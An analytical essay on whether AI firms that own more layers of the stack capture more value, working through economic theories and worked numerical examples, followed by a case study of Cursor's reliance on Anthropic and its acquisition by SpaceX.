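# Vertical integration in AI: do companies that own more of the stack keep more of the value?

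## The layers of an AI product and how to measure who profits

Vertical integration means that one firm owns two or more successive stages of production when it could instead have bought from or sold to another firm. The classic case is Henry Ford's River Rouge complex, which included everything from coal mines and rubber plantations to final car assembly (Kaiser and Obermaier, *Vertical (Dis-)Integration and Firm Performance*, 2020).

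AI products come out of a similar chain, called the stack, which runs from electricity and chips through data centres and trained models to the finished application and the work people do with it. Companies all along the chain have been building or buying their way into neighbouring layers. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* predicts that the company that integrates the most layers will win. The article supports this with examples of companies that have expanded, but gives almost no figures for what the expansion earned them. Whether owning more of the stack, or owning deep expertise in some field, lets a company keep more of the money is still an open question, and much of the confusion comes from how people measure "more".

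### What each layer sells

*AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026) lists the layers as energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips, and his essay argues for building much more of every layer. To measure who profits, it helps to add a sixth layer on top, the professional work.

At the bottom of the stack, a power producer such as Constellation Energy sells electricity by the megawatt-hour. Nvidia sells GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, singly or in whole racks. CoreWeave is a GPU cloud, which buys GPUs, installs them in data centres and rents them out by the hour or in blocks that customers reserve in advance. Inference is the running of a trained model to answer requests, and it is measured in tokens, small pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. In *Who Sells AI Inference, Explained*, Sean (2026) distinguishes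 the owner of a fleet of chips, who earns on committed capacity, from the seller of inference, who earns by the token or by the GPU kept ready.

Anthropic, a model maker, trains the Claude models and charges other companies by the token for using them. Each answer uses computing power that costs money (Rijo, *Explaining inference cost*, 2026). This is the main economic difference from older software, where one more use cost the seller almost nothing. Harvey, an application company, sells legal software to law firms on subscription. When the subscription price is fixed but the computing cost grows with every request, the heaviest users become the least profitable. *7 Ways to Handle Your AI Gross Margin Problem* (Rajaram, 2026) discusses usage fees and caps as responses to this problem. Finally, a law firm such as A&O Shearman sells the legal work, by the hour or for a fixed fee.

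The layers charge in different units, from megawatt-hours to lawyers' hours, so their price lists don't show who is doing well. *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026) makes them comparable by converting the whole chain into dollars per watt per year. Another way is to trace the payment for a single finished job through the layers.

### Value created and value captured

The value a product creates is what it is worth to its user minus the cost of the resources used to supply it, such as electricity and staff time. This cost excludes the prices that firms in the chain charge one another, because those prices include the seller's profit. Value capture is the part of the value created that a firm keeps.

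Suppose an application company sells AI contract reviews for $100 each, and each review is worth $300 to the client. For each review, the application company pays a model maker $40 and has $20 of other direct costs. The model maker spends $15 running the model. (Training costs are counted below, as capital.) The real costs are the $15 and the $20, so the review creates $265 of value ($300 minus $35). The client keeps $200 of it, the application company $40 and the model maker $25.

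| | Application company | Model maker | The two merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $40 | $100 |
| Direct costs | $60 | $15 | $35 |
| Profit | $40 | $25 | $65 |
| Gross margin | 40% | 62.5% | 65% |
| Share of the $265 created | 15.1% | 9.4% | 24.5% |

Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of supplying the product, as a share of revenue. The application company has a gross margin of 40%, but its gross profit is only 15% of the value created, because the client keeps three quarters. Gross margin also ranks the two firms in the wrong order, because the model maker has a much higher margin but a much smaller profit.

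Value can also move without any change in how much there is. If a rival appears and the price of a review drops to $70, the application company's profit falls from $40 to $10 and its margin to 14%, while the value created stays at $265. The client simply has $30 more of it. Brandenburger and Stuart (1996), in *Value-based Business Strategy*, made this exact with the idea of a firm's "added value": the value that the whole chain creates with the firm in it, minus what the chain would create without it. Under certain conditions, they showed, a firm cannot capture more than that. An application company with a perfect substitute next door has an added value of zero, however useful its product. (How the firms bargain over the rest is a matter for the theory of integration.)

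If the two firms merge and nothing else changes, the client still pays $100 for the same review. The merged firm has $35 of costs and a gross margin of 65%, higher than either firm had alone, but the merger has added no profit. Before the merger, the two firms together booked $140 of sales and $65 of profit, a combined margin of 46%. The merger turns the $40 payment between them into an internal transfer that no longer counts as revenue, so the same $65 of profit is divided by $100 of sales. Kaiser and Obermaier measure integration as value added divided by sales, and that ratio also rises when a firm takes over its supplier, because the firm buys less from outside while its sales stay constant.

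Comparing the margins of integrated and unintegrated companies is therefore close to useless on its own. A fairer test is the return on the extra capital that the second layer requires. Suppose the application company sells a million reviews a year, so that owning the model layer brings in an extra $25 million. If the layer cost $100 million to build or buy, the return is 25% a year, which most investors would accept. If it cost $500 million, the return is 5%, and the company might have earned more from government bonds. If a $100 million model goes out of date and needs replacing every two years, it costs $50 million a year, twice what it brings in, yet the merged firm would still report its 65% gross margin.

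The same issues arise outside AI. In *Is Vertical Integration Profitable?*, Buzzell (1983) used data on 1,649 manufacturing and processing businesses. He advised companies to estimate how the added investment would compare with the profits and to consider alternatives to owning every stage.

### Degrees of integration

Companies have several alternatives to owning a layer. The loosest is renting, where the application company pays a model maker for each token and owns no model. Renting ties up no capital and lets the company switch to a rival's model, but the model maker sets the price. A long-term contract secures supply, and perhaps the price, without a change of ownership. Contracts for computing can be very large. TechTalks puts Anthropic's payments for the use of Colossus, a supercomputer belonging to SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. The renter in such a deal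 carries more of an owner's risk if it can't easily leave.

An application company can also start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and alter, and train it further for particular tasks, which is called post-training. According to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026), Cursor, a coding assistant, made its Composer 2.5 model this way from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Harvey built a model on the newer Kimi K3. A company that does this has an in-house model and pays for computing without a model maker's per-token markup. But it is only partly integrated, because another company, Moonshot in these cases, did the first and most expensive training, and the next version depends on somebody releasing another good model.

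Training from scratch removes that dependence, but few application companies could afford it. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. The remaining route is a merger, which brings staff and customers along with the technology. SpaceX bought Cursor's developer, Anysphere, in June 2026 for $60 billion in shares. A buyer pays up front for the profits it expects, so if the price covers everything the business would have earned alone, the buyer gains only what the combination adds.

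Domain expertise fits on the same scale if a firm can own it. A company can't own a lawyer's sense of which clauses will cause trouble, because the lawyer can resign, but it can own a written review procedure, a set of test contracts graded by experts, or the record of how customers corrected its drafts. Cursor, for example, used its record of millions of coding sessions to train Composer. There is also a market for expertise, in which firms such as Mercor recruit lawyers and doctors to write and grade training material for model makers. So a company can hire expertise by the hour, build its own store of it, or buy a firm that has one.

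In the contract example, expertise might raise the $300 because the product catches clauses that a general model misses, or reduce the $20 because the drafts need less checking. Either change creates value, but whether the owner keeps any of it depends on how hard the expertise is for rivals to get and whether the owner has the rights to it. Those rights are far from certain when the expertise comes from clients' confidential contracts.

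### What the accounts can and cannot show

No company publishes the equivalent of the $300, so outsiders have to make do with gross margin, operating profit, return on capital and, occasionally, the price paid to acquire the company.

Companies and investors quote gross margin more than any other figure, and it depends heavily on which costs count as direct. OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance chiefs, includes payments for models, hosting and support staff, and notes that companies differ on whether to include the teams that look after existing customers. Inference should be easy to classify as a direct cost, but The Information reported in 2026 that some startups, including Cursor, book part of their inference spending as marketing. This raises their gross margins without changing their total losses. If the contract review company moved $15 of its $40 model bill into marketing, its gross margin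 would rise from 40% to 55%.

One argument for doing this comes from SaaStr's *High inference costs are OK*, which argues that a product good enough to spread by itself saves its maker money on finding customers, so spending on inference takes the place of spending on sales. That seems reasonable for free trials, but much less so for work that a customer has paid for, where the inference is the product. An outsider usually cannot see how a company has divided its inference costs between the two.

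How a company classifies its inference costs can greatly change its gross margin. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its cost of revenue as $7.5 billion, a gross margin of about 43%. People familiar with the numbers confirmed them to the Financial Times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). Ed Zitron, the AI sceptic who writes Where's Your Ed At, suspects that the $5.73 billion OpenAI booked as sales and marketing includes inference, a charge that Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI“57亿美元销售费用”* relays. Nobody has established that it does. If the entire $5.73 billion were inference, the most extreme case, the gross margin would be about −1%, but the operating loss would still be $20.92 billion.

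Sales through partners cause a similar problem. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay through the cloud companies as revenue and records the cloud companies' cut under sales and marketing. If a partner keeps $20 of a $100 sale and the computing costs $40, Anthropic's method gives a gross margin of 60%. A company that counted only the $80 it received would report 50% on the same sale. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's stock market filing for not breaking down what it pays to each of them or earns through each. Model makers also get computing at a discount from strategic partners, as Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) points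 out, so some of their apparent margin may be a partner's subsidy.

Operating profit is harder than gross margin to inflate by moving costs between lines of the income statement, because it subtracts marketing, research and administration as well as direct costs. This matters especially when comparing integrated firms. *Economies of Integration versus Bureaucracy Costs* (D'Aveni and Ravenscraft, 1994) found that integrated lines of business spent less on administration, advertising and research but had higher production costs. Gross margin would reflect the extra production costs but not the savings.

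A model maker's gross profit can be far higher than its operating profit. Epoch AI estimated from Anthropic's December 2025 projections that the company had a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue that year, or $1.8 billion of gross profit. Subtracting $4.1 billion for training and about $2.9 billion of other spending leaves a loss of $5.2 billion. Gross profit leaves out training costs, but operating profit makes a fast-growing company look worse than it is, because it subtracts this year's training costs from this year's sales even though much of the training is for models that will earn money later. Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by following a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5. It estimated that running the model produced a gross margin of about 30%, and that roughly nothing was left after salaries and marketing, before counting the research that produced the model.

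(Two neighbouring figures need more care still. EBITDA, the version of profit that the Anthropic projections used, leaves out depreciation, so a company that stops renting chips and buys them will see its EBITDA rise even if it saves no money. And net profit can swing on things that have nothing to do with selling AI: Anthropic's loss of roughly $80 billion in the first half of 2026 came from revaluing notes as its share price rose, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).)

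Return on capital comes closest to a fair test, but it is the hardest measure to get. A company that owns several layers seldom reports the capital in each one, and each layer's profit depends on the prices the company sets for sales between its own divisions. The capital figure is also unreliable because accountants mostly treat the cost of building expertise in-house as an expense in the year it occurs, so a firm whose main asset is know-how can show a high return on very little recorded capital. For firms that own chips, the return depends on how many years they assume the chips will last.

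The remaining measure is the sale price, which a buyer and seller actually agreed on. It reflects what the buyer expects to earn, perhaps from a combination that no other buyer could make, and in an all-share deal it also depends on the value of the buyer's own shares. SpaceX obtained its option to buy Cursor for $60 billion only months after a quarter in which, The Information reported, Cursor's gross margin was −23%. Such a price can make the founders and early investors very rich even if the business never earns a profit, so it is decent evidence of what the sellers captured but weak evidence about the firm that now owns both layers.

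## Why owning more layers might, or might not, raise a firm's share

When the application company and the model maker merged in the contract example, their combined profit stayed at $65 a review because the merger changed only who paid whom. The economic arguments for integration are that it can also change the price the client pays, the bargaining between the two sides, how much each invests, or what rivals can buy. Most of these arguments are much older than AI, and each depends on conditions that AI companies may or may not meet.

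### Who owns the scarce asset

EMI, a British music and electronics company, introduced the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973. The scanner's inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, shared a Nobel Prize in 1979. By then EMI had lost its market lead to Technicare and General Electric, and that year it needed another company to rescue it. In *Profiting from technological innovation*, Teece (1986) tried to explain why innovators often earn little while customers, imitators and other firms benefit.

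In a revised version of the article, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece attributes EMI's failure to two conditions. Competitors could take the scanner apart and copy its essential features, and hospitals needed training and servicing to use it, which General Electric could provide but EMI could not. Teece calls training and servicing complementary assets, meaning whatever a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it. Some complementary assets are generic, like the equipment for making running shoes, and many suppliers offer them. Others are specialized to the innovation, and few firms will build those for somebody else's product. When an invention is easy to copy and one firm controls a specialized asset the invention needs, that firm could conceivably take all the profit.

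Teece therefore advises an innovator with strong legal protection, whose complements are available from many suppliers, to use contracts and save its capital. If the invention is easy to copy and a specialized complement is critical, the innovator should try to own that complement, provided it has the money and imitators can't secure it first. He says owning every complement would be "prohibitively expensive", and doubts that any computer maker could keep up in chips, displays, disk drives and networking at once.

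For an application company, the AI model is a complement. If several model makers sell roughly equivalent models, the model is a generic asset and renting is the right choice. If only one model is good enough for the job, its owner controls the bottleneck. Model makers also need complements, including customers, computing and expertise in particular fields. In *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, Teece (2018) counts AI among the "enabling technologies", whose pioneers typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value. He adds that companies using open-source AI need complements of their own, such as good training data and a distinct product.

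The price of a scarce asset can offset the gain from owning it. Teece suggests that an innovator could buy complementary capacity before announcing its invention, while the capacity is still cheap. Nobody can do that with AI in 2026, because sellers' prices already reflect the profits they expect from it. So the theory is better for predicting that current owners of scarce assets will profit than for showing that other firms should buy those assets.

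### Two markups instead of one

Another argument is that two separate firms with market power charge more than would maximise their combined profit, because each adds a markup without regard to the other's sales. Economists call this double marginalisation and usually credit the idea to Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950). But Linnemer (2022), in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, traces it to Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 analysed separate monopolists selling the copper and zinc used to make brass. Linnemer also notes that Spengler's article has no formal proof.

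Suppose the demand for an AI product is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units sold. Each unit costs the model maker $20 in computing, and the application company's only cost is what it pays for the model. A single firm that owned both layers would maximise its profit, (P − 20)(100 − P), by charging $60. It would sell 40 units and earn $1,600.

If the firms are separate, the model maker charges the application company w per unit. The application company earns the most by setting its own price halfway between w and 100, so it sells (100 − w)/2 units. Knowing this, the model maker maximises its profit, (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, and also charges $60. But the application company then adds its own markup and charges $80.

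| | Separate firms | Merged firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price to customers | $80 | $60 |
| Units sold | 20 | 40 |
| Model maker's profit | $800 | – |
| Application company's profit | $400 | – |
| Total profit | $1,200 | $1,600 |
| Customers' gain | $200 | $800 |
| Value created | $1,400 | $2,400 |
| Firms' share of value | 86% | 67% |

The merger raises the firms' total profit by a third, but their share of the value created falls because customers gain even more from the lower price. A company can therefore be right to integrate for this reason and still end up with a smaller share. Each additional monopolist in the chain makes the original problem worse. If a third, such as a chip supplier, bears the $20 cost and sells to the model maker, Linnemer's formula gives a price of $90, and the three firms together earn only $700.

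The gain depends on both firms having market power. If several equally good model makers compete, they push the price of the model down to $20. The application company then charges $60 and earns the full $1,600 without owning a model, so buying a model maker would add nothing to its profit.

Two monopolists can avoid a double markup without merging if they use a better contract. In *Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization*, Kwoka and Slade (2020) describe a two-part price, in which the supplier charges its running cost for each unit plus a fixed fee. In the example, the application company pays $20 a unit, charges $60 and has $1,600 left before paying the fee. Any fee between $800 and $1,200 makes both firms better off than they were with separate markups. Kwoka and Slade point out that if only mergers could remove double markups, we might expect to find single integrated firms in most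 industries. They also cite evidence that pricing agreements between airlines leave some of the double markup in place, so a merger may still remove more of it than a contract does.

They also point out that a buyer can often use less of an overpriced input, as when a manufacturer replaces steel with plastic. An application company can send its easier requests to a smaller, cheaper model. This reduces the harm from the model maker's markup, so the two companies gain less by merging.

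The example leaves out the cost of training AI models. A model maker that sold every token for only what it cost to generate could never pay to train its next model, so part of its markup covers training. A merged firm would still have to pay that cost.

### Bargaining over the split

In practice, large customers and suppliers negotiate. Suppose one firm's model and another firm's application together produce $100 of value for the two firms to divide. Each firm has an outside option, which is what it could earn without the deal. A standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, gives each firm its outside option plus half of the surplus, which is the $100 minus both outside options.

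Suppose a model maker and an application company can earn $100 together, and they split equally any surplus over what they could earn separately. The model maker could earn $30 with its own application, and the application company has no alternative. The surplus is $70, so the model maker gets $65 (30 + 35) and the application company gets $35. If the application company could earn $60 by using an open-weight model, the surplus would shrink to $10, and the model maker would get $35 and the application company $65. The split would change even though they may well keep selling the same product with the same model.

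Under this rule, each extra dollar of outside option gains the firm that has it 50 cents, so the open-weight alternative gains the application company $30. If adapting the open-weight model costs $10, the company comes out $20 ahead, but if it trains its own model for $40 to get the same $30, it loses $10. The money spent on either model also creates no value if the company only ever uses the model as a threat.

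But the example assumes that the firms split the surplus equally. In some other theories of bargaining, an outside option matters only if it beats what the firm would have received anyway. Two evenly matched firms would then split the $100 equally, a $30 option would change nothing, and a $60 option would raise its owner's share only from $50 to $60. Rivals can download the open-weight model too, and if they use it to launch competing products, there may be less than $100 to divide.

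The revenue split can also affect how much revenue there is to share. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) analyses a "generalist" who builds a model and a specialist who improves it for one field. The two first agree on how to divide the revenue. The generalist then invests in the model, and afterwards the specialist decides how much to improve it. Better performance brings in more revenue, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

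Laufer and colleagues found that even a generalist with all the bargaining power may choose to share revenue with a specialist. If costs rise with the square of the improvement and the specialist's costs are lower, the generalist's best share is c₀/(2c₀ − c₁), where c₀ and c₁ measure how costly improvement is for the generalist and the specialist. For example, if the specialist's costs are half the generalist's, the generalist does best with two thirds of the revenue. It then earns a third more than it would by taking everything, because a specialist with no share does no work. If the specialist's costs are at least as high as the generalist's, the generalist takes all the revenue.

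Any split still gives each side only part of the reward for its own effort, so both do too little. In the two-thirds example, a single owner who could direct both investments would make 50% more profit than the two firms together, because the product would be better. But this assumes that the specialist would work just as hard after becoming an employee.

Laufer and colleagues also found that some specialists in their framework are free-riders, who sell the model in their field without improving it. Free-riders can make money because each field has only one specialist. An AI company that adds nothing to a rented model can't count on being the only one in its field.

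### When the contract runs out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, examine how one firm buying another affects effort. They define ownership as the right to make any decision about an asset that no contract has settled. If a publisher wants a second print run and its contract with the printer doesn't cover one, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

This matters most when a firm has to invest before it knows what it will need. Suppose an application company can spend $40 tuning its product to one model. The tuning would add $60 of value with that model and none with any other. Once the application company has spent the money, the model maker can demand a higher price, which economists call hold-up. If they split the $60 equally, the application company gets $30 and loses $10 overall. Expecting this, the company doesn't invest, and the $20 of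 net value is never created.

If the application company owned the model, it could keep the whole $60. Earlier writers mostly considered only this benefit, but Grossman and Hart showed that ownership also has a drawback. The people who run the acquired firm lose control over their own work, so the buyer can hold them up in turn, and they will put less into it. The buyer can't solve this by promising to interfere only when it helps, because the rights it acquires are those that nobody could list in advance. A merger is worthwhile only if the buyer's gain in productivity exceeds the loss at the firm it buys. The two firms should stay separate if each one's decisions mostly affect its own results.

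Grossman and Hart apply the theory to insurance, where the important asset is the client list. An independent agent owns the list, while an agent employed by the insurer does not. The record of how customers corrected an AI product's drafts is a similar asset, and a company could own that record without owning the model.

In this theory, ownership matters only when the firms can't specify the important decisions in a contract at the start. A model maker can promise a price and a date before which it won't retire a model, but it can hardly promise how its next model will handle an unusual indemnity clause. The problem is less serious when more of the application company's work would carry over to another model.

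### Shutting out rivals

A merger can also raise a firm's profit by harming rivals. The integrated firm can deny them an input or a market, or offer it on worse terms, which is called foreclosure. The traditional objection is that a chain of production contains only one monopoly profit, which a monopoly supplier can collect without buying the firms it supplies.

Hart and Tirole (1990) replied in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* that the supplier may be unable to collect it. Suppose, using the numbers from the pricing example, that a model maker sells an application company 40 units for $2,400, the full amount that customers will pay for them at $60 each. The model maker earns $1,600. But it can then sell another 20 units to a competing application, which pushes the customer price down to $40. The competitor would pay up to $800 for units that cost $400 to supply, so the model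 maker could gain another $400. The first application company would be left with $1,600 of sales on a $2,400 purchase. Foreseeing this, it refuses to pay $2,400. If it merged with the model maker, the merged firm would bear the $800 loss itself, so it would not supply the competitor and the price would stay at $60.

This version of the argument holds only if supply deals are private and exclusive contracts are hard to enforce. It also fails if another model maker can serve the excluded company equally well. Published token prices weaken it, but privately negotiated discounts would bring the problem back.

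Hart and Tirole describe two more versions that rely on bargaining. When two suppliers have spare capacity, one may buy a customer to secure its orders. If the other supplier stays in business, the merged pair's share of the industry's profit rises, the other firms' share falls, and customers pay the same as before. When supply is scarce, a buyer may merge with a supplier to have its own needs met first. This case would fit a shortage of computing power, or a model maker that has its own coding assistant and withholds its best model from a competitor such as Cursor. Rivals can respond by merging too, so the first mover's advantage may not last.

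A merger meant to foreclose rivals is hard to tell from one meant to solve a hold-up problem. Both motives are strongest where there are few good suppliers, and Hart and Tirole concede that outsiders will struggle to separate them.

### What a second layer costs

A firm has to weigh these possible gains against the cost of the extra layer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects estimates of what OpenAI's training runs cost: about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4 million to $5 million for GPT-3, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4, and roughly $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The paper contrasts these with the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported cost of under $6 million. The DeepSeek figure covers only a final training run, not the research and earlier experiments, so it understates what a newcomer would have to spend.

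The contract review company gained $25 a review from owning its model. To earn back $500 million in training costs before the model went out of date in two years, it would have to sell 10 million reviews a year, ten times its actual sales. A model maker can spread the same cost over thousands of customers. An application company that trains a model only for its own use gives up this ordinary gain from specialization. Adapting an open-weight model costs far less than training a new one.

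Integration also hurts management. Hart and Tirole note that an acquired unit no longer has its own share price, which makes it harder to judge its managers' performance and reward them for it.

Owning a model can also discourage a company from using anyone else's. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, studied this mathematically over two periods. In the first, a model maker sets a fee and decides how much to publish about its model, and an application company decides how much effort to spend adapting it. In the second, a rival model appears and the application company chooses between them. Whatever the first model maker published makes the rival's model easier to adapt, but the application company's experience with the first model makes it easier to stay.

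If the first model maker and the application company merge, the fee between them disappears. The merged firm keeps all the revenue from extra use, so it puts more effort into adaptation. But in the main version of the analysis, it must use its own model in both periods, even when the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues proved that the merger raises the two firms' joint profit if experience with one model is valuable enough, but can reduce it otherwise.

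With the paper's illustrative values, adaptation effort in the first period doubles after the merger, from 3.1 to 6.3. If experience with the model has no value, effort in the second period drops from 14.1 to 6.3 because the merged firm can't switch, and joint profit over both periods is 28% lower than without the merger. The merged firm breaks even only when its first-period experience cuts the cost of further adaptation by about 44%.

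These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real company. Xu and colleagues assume that the two models are equally capable, so the loss would be larger if the rival's model were much better. In an extension, they also let the merged firm rent the rival's model for some of its work, which makes the loss smaller. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on whether a model's owner is willing to let its own application use a competitor's model.

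### If models become commodities

Grogan goes furthest in arguing against owning a model. He argues that models are becoming commodities, sold by nearly identical suppliers at close to the cost of running them. Training data comes mostly from the public internet, efficient training methods are published, and open-weight models, in his view, have caught up with the best closed ones. Much recent improvement has come from post-training and from connecting models to other tools, which cost less than increasingly large training runs. GPT-5, for example, used less computing in its initial training than GPT-4.5.

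On this view, the profit moves to deployment. Grogan expects four assets to hold their value: proprietary data, the systems and approvals needed to use AI in serious work, staff with security clearances, and a record of reliable operation. He compares model makers to railway companies, which built the lines while steel producers and grain traders who used them accumulated the wealth. He also expects cloud companies to do well, because moving large amounts of data to a competitor is slow and expensive, whereas a customer can replace a model "in an afternoon".

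The evidence for the first half of this is mixed. By Grogan's own figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue tripled from about $3 billion in May 2025 to $9 billion at the end of the year, months after DeepSeek had released R1 for anyone to download. Epoch AI's estimate of a 40% gross margin for Anthropic in 2025 also suggests that customers were paying well above the running cost. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. As long as customers will pay for that lead, the leading models aren't commodities, though last year's may be.

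Changing the model supplier may take an afternoon, but Xu and colleagues point out that a company also has to redo its tests and adjustments for a model whose weaknesses it doesn't yet know. Specialists such as Harvey have changed models, so switching is possible, but it is unclear how much of their earlier work they could keep.

Even if Grogan is right about models, the profit may not go to application companies. The valuable data in his examples belongs to their customers: a hospital system with thirty years of patient records, a financial institution and a law firm. If models are cheap and many application companies compete for these customers, the customers may keep most of the gain.

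### What to expect of real firms

The arguments lead to different expectations about companies' prices, profits and behaviour:

- On Teece's theory, an application company keeps its profit if it has customers, data or expertise that rivals can't copy, whether or not it owns a model. Companies that already reach the customers, such as Google and Apple, should profit from AI even if their models are no better than other people's.
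- If double markups are the main problem, a merged company should cut its price and sell more. The gain should be large where the application company had only one usable model to choose from, and close to zero where it had several.
- If bargaining power matters most, an application company's model bill should fall once it has a credible alternative, even if it goes on renting. Model makers that launch their own applications should be able to demand better terms from the companies they supply.
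- Hold-up should lead to mergers or very long contracts where one side has spent heavily on something with no other use, such as a data centre built for a single tenant. Where Grossman and Hart's cost of ownership is high, key people should leave the acquired firm or its work should slow down.
- Where foreclosure is the motive, the merged firm's gains should come out of its rivals' profits or its customers' pockets. It should be most tempting when chips or computing are scarce.
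- Because training is expensive, application companies with modest sales should do worse by training from scratch than by renting or adapting a model. Companies tied to their own model should lose ground whenever somebody else's moves ahead.
- If models are becoming commodities, model makers' gross margins should shrink as open-weight models catch up, and model makers should be moving into applications and services to escape.

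Prices help distinguish the removal of a double markup, which lowers them, from foreclosure, which keeps them high. But cheaper computing also lowers AI prices, whoever owns the layers, so a price cut after a merger is weak evidence that the merger removed a markup if competitors that still rent their models have made the same cut.

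## Cursor: from renting models to being bought by SpaceX

Four MIT classmates founded Anysphere, the company behind the coding assistant Cursor, in 2022. *Millions of Coders Love This AI Startup. Can It Last?* (Au Yeung, 2025) reports that the company began as an encrypted messaging start-up and that the founders started building Cursor in a living room in 2023. Cursor was an improved version of VS Code, Microsoft's open-source code editor. Developers could use Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's models and several others without leaving the editor. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) argues that this neutrality was part of the appeal.

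Cursor was already partly integrated in 2025, but it rented the model for the step that needed the most capable one. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, described the process in an interview with the analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Cursor's Conundrum*. Cursor's own small models chose the parts of a customer's code that mattered for a request. A rented model then sketched the change, and another of Cursor's models turned the sketch into edits that could run to thousands of lines. Autocomplete, which has to respond within about 300 milliseconds, ran entirely on Cursor's models.

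### Sales and suppliers

Sulat's *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months* lists Cursor's early revenue milestones, and *Cursor*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra, gives a later estimate. All the figures are run-rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $1 million | Sulat |
| January 2025 | $100 million | Sulat |
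| June 2025 | $500 million | Sulat |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | The Information |
| February 2026 | $2 billion | Sulat |
| March 2026 | $2.7 billion | The Information |
| May 2026 | $4 billion | Sacra |

When sales double every few months, the run-rate is far above what customers have paid. Cursor's revenue for the fiscal year to January 2026 was about $770 million, up from $32 million the year before, according to 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese-language history of the company.

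A lot of this money went to Anthropic. 鲍 relays an estimate from an employee familiar with the numbers that Cursor's purchases made up 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue in Cursor's "early" period. That is hard to reconcile with other figures. By Grogan's numbers, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $3 billion in May 2025, when Cursor's was around $500 million. If Cursor had spent all its revenue on Claude, it would have supplied about a sixth of Anthropic's. The employee may have meant a very early month, or only part of Anthropic's business.

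Still, Cursor was clearly a very large customer. Founderboat's *We are in a market that's had an iPod moment* (2025) summarises an interview in which Truell said that Cursor's traffic made up a significant part of its suppliers' revenue, and that they had to plan their computing capacity around Cursor's growth.

### Flat prices and metered costs

Cursor charged many of its users a fixed monthly subscription but paid its suppliers by the token. Suppose 100 developers pay $20 a month each. Ninety of them use $8 worth of tokens each, and the other ten use $150 worth each. The ninety light users bring in $1,800 and cost $720, a gross margin of 60%. The ten heavy users bring in $200 and cost $1,500. The gross margin across all 100 users is −11%.

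Cursor had roughly this problem in August 2025. In *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost*, Dotan (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the figures, that its overall gross margin was negative. The biggest losses came from a subset of individual developers whose use left Cursor with huge bills from Anthropic. Large companies, which paid partly per seat and partly by use, were far more profitable. Cursor was in no immediate danger, because it had around $1 billion in cash and only about 150 employees.

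Pricing changes at Anthropic added to the pressure. On 30 May 2025 Anthropic introduced "priority tiers", in which customers commit money up front for a guaranteed flow of tokens. It also raised the cost of prompt caching, which lets a coding tool reuse long passages of code at less than full price. In mid-June Cursor sharply changed its subscribers' usage limits and introduced a $200-a-month plan.

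Ed Zitron, whom MBI Deep Dives quotes at length, argues that Anthropic exploited Cursor's dependence to raise prices, forcing Cursor to degrade its service. The timing fits his argument, but Cursor already had a reason to limit heavy users, who cost it more than they paid. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, so Anthropic's published tiers may not show what Cursor paid.

The investor Chris Paik, also quoted by MBI Deep Dives, described the problem more generally. Cursor's users wanted the best coding model available, but Cursor couldn't control which model that was or what it cost. Demanding users would leave if Cursor switched to a weaker model, but if it kept offering the best one at a flat price, its heaviest users would cost it more and more.

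OpenAI, an early investor in Anysphere that had once tried to buy it, released GPT-5 in August 2025. Dotan thought the model might end Cursor's dependence on Claude by giving it a second good supplier. But in the quarter to January 2026, Cursor's gross margin was −23%, so it spent $123 on direct costs for every $100 of sales. At the $1.2 billion run-rate that Sacra estimates for the end of 2025, that would be a gross loss of around $70 million in three months. The actual loss was probably larger, because Cursor recorded part of its inference spending as marketing.

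### Claude Code

By then, Anthropic was also a competitor. Its coding agent, Claude Code, takes an instruction from a developer and carries out the whole task. 鲍 reports that before Claude Code's release, Anthropic executives privately assured Cursor's management that it was more of a research project than a major commercial effort. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualized revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

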